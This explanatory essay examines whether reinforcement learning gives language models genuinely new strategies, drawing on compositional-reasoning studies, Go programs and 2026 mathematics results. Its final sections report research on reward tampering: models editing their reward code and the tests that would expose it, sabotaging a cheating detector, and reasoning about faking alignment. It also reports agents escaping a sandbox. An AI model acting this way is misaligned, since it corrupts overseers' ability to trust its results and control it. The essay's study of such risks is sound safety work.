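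One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on single operations and another on sequences, for the same number of steps. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30. Training on single operations improved accuracy on those operations but gave only small gains on sequences of insertions, and little or no gain on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions. Training on sequences improved accuracy on sequences and preserved or improved accuracy on single operations. He, Li and colleagues saw the same asymmetry in two other models, and *OMEGA* also found that RL on separate mathematical skills didn't reliably help with problems that combined them.

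Training on sequences lets a model practise several operations in each rollout, so the comparison with single-operation training isn't entirely even. But that doesn't explain why single-operation training carried over so poorly. If errors were independent, raising accuracy per operation from 95% to 97% would raise success on a 30-operation sequence from 21% to 40%. Something other than single-operation accuracy must often limit success, for instance keeping track of intermediate results that differ from anything in the single-operation problems.

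The clearest case was building a segment tree, a structure that summarises a list by summarising separate parts and merging the results. All the models did the individual operations almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the model trained on single operations quickly fell to near zero as the full task grew. The model trained on the full task did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply. To build the tree, a model has to use results it produced much earlier, whereas in a simple chain it needs only the latest one.

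Developers can create joined problems from ordinary ones. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defined X as the answer to one mathematics problem, replaced a number in a second problem with Y, and added a sentence such as "Y is 6 less than X". The model must solve the first problem to get the value of Y it needs for the second.

The researchers trained four Qwen3 models on two-part problems and tested them on three-part ones:

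| Model | Three-part accuracy after RL on ordinary problems | Three-part accuracy after RL on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These gains are large, but they don't show that RL taught the models from scratch to join problems. The 30-billion-parameter model could solve more than half of the three-part problems before RL. If its errors on the three parts were independent, an increase from 84% to 92% accuracy on each part would account for its whole gain. Better mathematics and better tracking of the parts could both contribute to that gain.

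Two controls on the 4-billion-parameter model indicate that the dependence between the parts matters. Its average score on six ordinary benchmarks was 28.1% after RL on the original problems and 30.3% after RL on the same number of two-part problems. When Xu and colleagues trained it on pairs of unlinked problems, the score was 24.8%. When they linked the problems but supplied the intermediate value, it was 28.0%.

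Joining easy problems also makes them useful for training again, because a GRPO group gives no signal when every rollout succeeds. If a model solves each of two problems 95% of the time, all rollouts succeed in 66% of groups of eight when it trains on one problem, but in only 44% when it has to solve both.

### How training can favour the wrong chain

The main obstacle discussed so far is a shortage of successes, but successes can also reinforce the wrong way of joining skills. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) studies this in a simplified model that already has a fixed set of skills and only has to learn which one to use at each step. Training reinforces the choices in rollouts whose final result passes a checker.

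They define the task-advantage ratio, for a given skill at a given step, as

ρ = P(success | the model uses this skill) / P(success | the model uses another skill).

Training makes the skill more likely at that step if ρ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. The reason becomes clear when we rearrange their formula for the average update, which is proportional to

P(the model uses this skill | success) − P(the model uses this skill).

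Suppose the model uses the right skill in half of its rollouts, and succeeds in 3% of those and 1% of the others. Then ρ is 3, and 75% of the successful rollouts contain the right skill. Reinforcing the successful rollouts therefore raises the skill's probability above 50%, even though the reward doesn't indicate which step was correct.

If the right skill at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α, every wrong one has a ratio below 1, and this stays true as the model improves, training provably finds the correct chain. The number of updates needed grows at most in proportion to

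(1 + 1/α) · S² / m²,

apart from a logarithmic factor. Here S is the number of steps, and m is the smaller of the permitted failure rate and the lowest initial probability of choosing the right skill at any step. Doubling the length of the chain therefore makes the bound only about four times as large.

This bound is on the number of updates, not rollouts, and the analysis assumes that the algorithm keeps sampling on each prompt until it finds a success. In the twenty-step example, if any mistake ruins the result, ρ is infinite at every step and the bound is at its lowest, but a success still takes about a million rollouts. If the model can recover from each mistake half the time, about one rollout in 315 succeeds, and ρ is still 2. Tasks that tolerate some mistakes are therefore much better suited to this kind of learning.

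Frequent success doesn't guarantee a useful signal either. Suppose a model must decide whether a hidden selection from 20 bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and has to learn which bits to include. Any wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time, so the model often succeeds. But choosing correctly about one bit helps only if all the other choices are correct too. For a model that starts by choosing at random, α is about one in 524,000, and training would take an enormous number of updates.

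Training can even settle on a wrong chain. In an example from Barzilai and colleagues, a model chooses twice between skill 1 and skill 2. Choosing skill 1 both times always succeeds, choosing skill 2 both times succeeds on half of the prompts, and mixing the two always fails.

Let p be the initial probability of choosing skill 1 at each step. If the model uses skill 1 at one step, it succeeds when it also uses skill 1 at the other, which has probability p. If it uses skill 2, its chance of success is (1 − p)/2. The ratio for skill 1 is therefore

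ρ = 2p / (1 − p),

which is above 1 only if p is above one third. At p = 40%, skill 1 leads to success 40% of the time and skill 2 only 30%, so training moves towards the perfect solution. At p = 25%, the figures are 25% and 37.5%, so training moves towards skill 2. The average reward rises from 34% to 50% while the perfect solution disappears. More rollouts don't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited batches.

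The same effect may have contributed to the failure in the finite arithmetic task. The answer there is one of eleven symbols, so a random guess is right one time in eleven. If a model guessed in all eight rollouts of every group, 53% of groups would contain at least one success. But solving the first part correctly raises the chance of success only if the model uses the result in the next part. If it never does, ρ is 1 for the correct first part, and RL does not favour it. Two-part examples would change this by teaching the model to use the first answer in the second part.

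The theory simplifies a great deal. It assumes that skills never change and that learning what to do at one step does not affect the other steps.

### The conditions for learning composition

RL can teach a model to join its skills if some training rollouts contain a solution that joins them correctly, and if correct steps raise the chance of reward more than shortcuts do. The initial successes can be rare, since Gemma learned from a very low success rate. For both Qwen models, 100 mixed examples were enough for learning to start.

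The skills also have to work inside a chain, and testing them alone can be misleading. Qu taught some models only the digit-moving operation, then gave them 300 examples of mixed sequences. These models still failed almost every test of the addition operation by itself, but they sometimes used it correctly within a sequence. RL raised their pass@1 from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts. Another proposed test gives the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measures how often it finishes. A large improvement over its unaided success rate would suggest that the model has the later skills but has trouble reaching the point where it can use them.

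Earlier training can get a model used to chaining steps without showing it complete solutions. Abdulsalam and colleagues pre-trained small models on a puzzle language in which a step either expands a symbol into several or contracts several into one, then used RL to teach them to contract long strings. RL led the models to combine several contractions into one step only if one contraction had often followed another in the pre-training data. In a control group's data, contractions were about as common overall but occurred less often in a row, and RL did not produce the same behaviour.

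Finally, the RL problems have to require the model to join skills, with few enough parts that it sometimes succeeds. The 4-billion-parameter model from Xu and colleagues averaged 29.8% on the six benchmarks after training only on three-part problems, slightly less than with two-part problems. It averaged 36.4% after training on one-part, then two-part, then three-part problems, although the extra training probably accounts for some of that difference.

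## New in effect: what counts as a new strategy

Whether a solution made by joining parts counts as a new strategy depends on the unit of comparison. RL adds no tokens to a model's vocabulary, so none of the tokens it produces are new. Almost every long response is new, though, because even a base model practically never writes the same one twice. A useful comparison needs a unit larger than a token and smaller than a full response.

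### Outcomes, plans and steps

A result passes the outcome test if the trained model gets it within a few attempts and the base model probably wouldn't get it on any affordable budget. Applying the test therefore requires choosing a budget. OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the newsletter *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. At that price, a 10,000-token response costs 30 cents, and $1 million buys about 3.3 million of them. That many responses would almost certainly include a success if each had a one-in-a-million chance, but almost certainly wouldn't if the chance were one in a billion. If prices fell a thousandfold, the rarer success would no longer count as new, even though neither model had changed.

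A strategy passes the plan test if its sequence of steps never appears in the base model's samples, not even in samples that carry out the steps incorrectly. Whether a strategy passes depends on how finely we describe the plan. After RL on problems that apply two string functions in turn, the model trained by Yuan and colleagues could sometimes solve problems that apply three. The three-function solution uses a familiar plan if we describe the plan as "apply each function in turn", but it may be new if we count each number of functions as a separate plan.

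The step test, the strictest, requires at least one necessary step that never appears in the base model's samples. None of the 26 decisive steps that Yang checked would pass. A step can also be missing from the samples only because the model seldom gets far enough to need it. Suppose a model reaches the right point in one attempt in 1,000 and then takes the step half the time. A thousand samples from the beginning would miss the step 61% of the time, but a few samples from a correct partial solution would reveal it.

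A plan is new if it contains a new step or combines familiar steps in a new way. An outcome can be new even when the plan and all its steps are familiar, such as the correct result of a long calculation in which the base model nearly always makes a mistake somewhere.

### Exploring, combining and transforming

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) draws similar distinctions between three forms of human creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds possibilities that nobody had noticed within an established style of thought, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before.

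Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted this typology in *OMEGA* to test RL on mathematics. They wrote 40 problem generators and used GRPO to train two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 problems at a time. They then tested each model on new problems of the same kind and on problems that required more than the training problems did.

The extra problems for exploratory generalisation were harder versions of the training problems, such as counting rectangles inside a twelve-sided figure after practice on an eight-sided one. RL helped, but unevenly. On logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 61 percentage points at the training difficulty and 53 on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. When the task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, RL on the two easiest levels raised accuracy on the third level only from 6% to 10%. Accuracy on the fifth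 level stayed at 3% even after RL on the first four.

For compositional generalisation, the model practised two skills separately and then faced problems that required both. For example, it learned to find common divisors of whole numbers and to find roots of polynomials, and then had to find the common divisor of two polynomials. RL did not improve results on that combination and produced small gains on most others. The gains were larger when the skills were closely related, at 7.5 and 15 points on the two best pairings.

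The transformative problems looked like the training problems but made the practised method too long to be practical. In training, the model might count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by listing cases. The test problem supplies n − 1 copies of each of three letters and asks for the number of n-letter words. Listing cases becomes unmanageable as n grows, but a shorter method is to take all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that need n copies of one letter, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3.

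On most of these problems, accuracy stayed near zero after RL. It rose by 10 points on one set, but when the researchers read the solutions, they found that the model was still using the old method and had solved only problems easy enough for it. On problems about the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell from 70% before RL to 40% afterwards, apparently because practice on the familiar method had displaced a better one.

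*OMEGA* concludes that RL struggles to produce new patterns of reasoning, but its experiment supports only a narrower conclusion, that practising an old strategy mostly doesn't produce a new one as a by-product. The training never rewarded the new method. The familiar method could solve every training problem, so each success made it more common. The training also never rewarded combining skills, because the model never practised them together. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar failure after RL on single functions, and it largely disappeared when RL included pairs. The weak transfer to perfectly repeating motion in Sun and colleagues' DELTA puzzles also fits the narrower conclusion.

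A strategy that is transformative relative to the training problems needn't be new to the model. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard technique in school combinatorics, so it was almost certainly in the pre-training text. A better test of discovery would be to first search the base model's samples for the required method, then apply RL to the transformative problems themselves.

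### What reinforcement learning did in Go

In the game of Go, RL produced new outcomes and new plans years before anyone applied it to mathematical reasoning in language models. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), AlphaGo combined a network that imitated human experts on 30 million positions, RL through games against itself, and a search of possible continuations.

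AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of the second game, astonished expert commentators. The program's estimate of the chance that a human would play it was about one in 10,000. Around 325 points were empty, so a player choosing among them at random would have been about 30 times as likely to play there. The network had learned to avoid such moves. Yet the move fails the step test, because 30,000 samples at one in 10,000 would have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

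Search allowed the program to choose this move. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program explores many continuations from the current position. At each point it follows the move with the highest sum of a bonus and an estimate of how good the move has turned out to be so far. The bonus is larger for moves to which the policy gives a higher probability, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move. The program can therefore still choose a move to which the policy gives a low probability if the positions after it are estimated to be good.

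The move is therefore poor evidence about what RL can do by sampling alone. In the version of AlphaGo that its developers described in 2016, search even worked better with the human-imitating network than with the RL-trained one, although the RL-trained network was the stronger player on its own. The developers thought this was because humans consider a more varied set of moves. Base models that overtake their RL-trained versions at large k also benefit from greater variety.

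AlphaGo's successors are a stronger case because they started with no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which received only the rules. It rediscovered popular human chess openings during training and then defeated Stockfish, a leading chess program.

In Go, a player that moves at random makes any given legal move about once in 250 tries, so none of the moves AlphaZero learned to play would pass the step test. The random player's chance of making a particular sequence of ten moves is about 10⁻²⁴, so AlphaZero's longer plans would easily pass the plan test. RL only changed how often AlphaZero made moves it could already make, but this hardly limited what it could learn.

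Language models don't automatically share the advantages that made this possible, the largest of which is probably self-play. A beginner has practically no chance against a champion, but two copies of the same beginner each win about half their games. A group of 16 games with even odds contains both a win and a loss 99.997% of the time, so training has a signal from the start. As the player improves, so does its opponent, and *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the result as a natural curriculum that runs from easy examples to hard ones. The difficulty of a mathematics problem, by contrast, doesn't adjust to how well the model is doing.

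Search also lets the policy learn from something better than its own samples. AlphaGo Zero, the first of the programs to train without human games, ran 1,600 simulations for each move and trained its network towards the moves the search selected. GRPO can reinforce only responses that the policy generated unaided. But search during training isn't essential. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained QZero from scratch without search. After five months on seven GPUs, it played at about AlphaGo's level.

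Finally, the rules of Go determine the winner exactly and with very little computation, so a program can learn from millions of games without exploiting a grader's mistakes.

### The mathematics of 2026

Formal mathematics allows equally exact scoring. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the Korean newspaper Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), DeepMind translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and trained AlphaProof on them with RL in the style of AlphaZero. For a hard problem, AlphaProof also generates millions of similar ones and learns from solving them, which gives it easier practice than the original problem alone. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth.

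AI systems have since gone far beyond competition problems. In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid motion. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes both results as part of six months of extraordinary progress. These proofs were new, so the systems could not have copied them from their training text.

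The dispute about RL, however, is about how a trained model compares with its own base model. OpenAI gave an internal model roughly 4,000 problems, and the results fell into 372 families, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). If each family came from a different problem, the model succeeded on about one problem in eleven. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. So this system's successes were not one-in-a-billion accidents. We don't know how rare they would have been for its base model, because the reasoning summaries, computation figures and attempt counts that OpenAI released all describe the final system.

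Developers have disclosed more about RL in other models, but not enough to answer the question. OpenAI says it trained the GPT-5.6 models with RL that rewards successful reasoning, but it keeps the data and methods secret. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its model MAI-Thinking-1 improved steadily over many thousands of RL steps and did not rely on imitating another model's output. Both sides of the dispute would predict a steady rise in accuracy.

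OpenAI and Anthropic describe the role of RL differently. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that pre-training creates a model's latent capabilities and that RL and other techniques "elicit" them. He reports that the mathematical breakthroughs began when OpenAI upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity, or average surprisal per token, of about 0.76 on a test set of the company's code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replies for Anthropic that log-perplexity doesn't depend on RL, and that RL teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

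IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an index by the research group Epoch.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored far above GPT-4o, even though their loss was practically the same. They also scored above GPT-4.5, which had a clearly lower loss. The blogger thezvi concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pre-training.

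These figures make it hard to dismiss RL as a minor finishing step, but the gains also partly come from other kinds of fine-tuning and longer reasoning when answering. *The Coverage Principle* showed that models with equal loss can differ in coverage. We also can't tell from a higher score whether the base model could have found the same answers with many more attempts.

The timing of the breakthroughs doesn't separate the effects of pre-training and RL either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Better pre-training probably contributed to the mathematical breakthroughs, perhaps by making crucial ideas common enough for RL to find and reinforce. In that case, both stages would deserve credit.

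An outcome can also seem unobtainable only because nobody has tried to obtain it. For example, an early version of OpenAI's model Astra solved ten major open problems with tokens that would have cost about $2,000. Among other results, it proved that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central question in group theory. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that two existing models, Sol and Fable, then proved the same result in their ordinary chat interfaces. The people who asked them already knew that a proof existed, which may have helped. Even so, both models could probably have found the proof before Astra did, so by the outcome test the ability to prove the result did not first appear with Astra, although the result was new to mathematics.

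The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected it to take either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, which are close to Boden's transformational and combinational forms respectively. Alpöge's account, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, fits the second better. The combination was partly human, because Alpöge had the idea of combining two different approaches from a simplified setting and guided the work to a suitable analogue. Claude then supplied dozens of surprising steps, including some of the boldest. For example, it proposed making a chain of operations as long as the square root of the range of numbers under study. Anthropic could test whether the base model would ever suggest such a step in the same context by sampling from it at that point.

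The proof is divided into files that can be checked separately, so its improbability as a single text is also irrelevant. It has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Suppose a model had a 50% chance of writing each file correctly. Its chance of getting them all right in one pass would be about 10⁻⁵²⁷³⁷. If Lean checked each file as the model finished it, and the model retried each file until it passed, the whole proof would take about 350,000 tries at single files. This leaves out the difficulty of finding the argument, but it shows how a system can reliably produce a text that its model would almost never write in one pass.

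### Reward tampering

Developers also want to know whether RL could produce unwanted behaviour that they have never seen in the base model. Denison and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, using a series of tasks in which a language model could earn reward by gaming the instructions. In the mildest task, the model could agree with a user's political views. In a later one, it could edit a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete.

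In the last task, which the researchers never trained on, the model had access to the code that calculated its own reward. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to change its reward in 100,000 trials. After training on the milder tasks, a model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also altered the tests that could have exposed the change.

The trained model's rate was about one in 728. By the 3/N bound, the helpful-only model's rate was probably below one in 33,000, so the milder training raised the rate by a factor of at least about 45 without rewarding the final behaviour. Retraining the model not to game the earlier tasks reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

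The increase matters because it would give further RL more tampering to reinforce. At a rate of one in 728, a training run with 768 rollouts per step would produce about one case of tampering per step, and each case would earn a high reward. At the earlier rate, a case would have appeared at most once every 43 steps.

Reward-file edits were practically absent from the earlier samples, but they are easy for a model that can write code, so the low rate reflected the model's inclinations rather than a lack of ability. A rare success in mathematics often requires several difficult ideas, while tampering may require only one unlikely decision and a few lines of ordinary code. A change in a handful of token probabilities could therefore make tampering common.

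Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) used a setup closer to real training. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in the prompt, and then applied RL in some of Anthropic's own coding environments where such cheating was possible. One trick was to end the program early with a code that signals success, before any test could fail.

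As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations where RL had never rewarded such behaviour. When the researchers asked it to work on code for their own project, it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed 75% to 90% of this wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. Evidently, both the cheating and the meaning the model attached to it affected what else it learned.

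Because the researchers supplied the tricks in advance, the experiment can't show that RL would have discovered them from a tiny initial probability. It is better evidence that a behaviour like the sabotage can become common without earning any reward itself, because it shares weights with a behaviour that does.

More recent evidence comes mostly from finished systems. ETV Bharat reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped from their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Attributing this behaviour to RL would require counting how often the base model attempts such an escape with the same tools. According to IT之家, automated misalignment scores for Anthropic's recent models improved with size, falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the models' growing awareness of being evaluated makes these scores harder to interpret.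 A behaviour that occurs once in 728 responses would also barely change an average score. Kaplan also warns that flawed reward environments can directly cause models to chase scores.

### When a clean sample is reassuring

Finding no case of a behaviour in the base model's samples is less reassuring when the training run is longer. By the 3/N bound, zero cases in 100,000 samples would still allow about ten cases in 345,600 rollouts, the length of Sun and colleagues' plateau. In the small-model experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, about one run in ten learned a behaviour after ten successes. To expect fewer than one case during training, a developer would need about three samples without the behaviour for every planned rollout, or 150 billion for the hypothetical run with 50 billion rollouts.

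The samples also have to come from the training conditions. A model can't tamper with its reward code if it has no access to it, and truncated sampling can hide a behaviour that appears at the training settings. Importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues used it, can find rarer behaviours than plain sampling can.

Even a sufficiently large clean sample describes only the starting policy. It is good evidence about a whole training run if nothing rewarded during training makes the behaviour more likely. We can reasonably assume this for a proof that depends on several obscure ideas, provided no easier problems lead up to it, but it is a poor assumption for reward tampering because milder forms of cheating may earn reward and the remaining steps are simple.

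Developers can check the assumption in two ways. They can write the opening of the unwanted behaviour, such as a sentence proposing to edit the reward file, and measure how often the model continues it. If it usually does, only the opening is rare, and training needs to change very little. They can also repeat the sampling at checkpoints during RL. In the experiment by Denison and colleagues, 100,000 samples from the helpful-only model gave no warning, but a few thousand from the model trained on the milder tasks would probably have given one.
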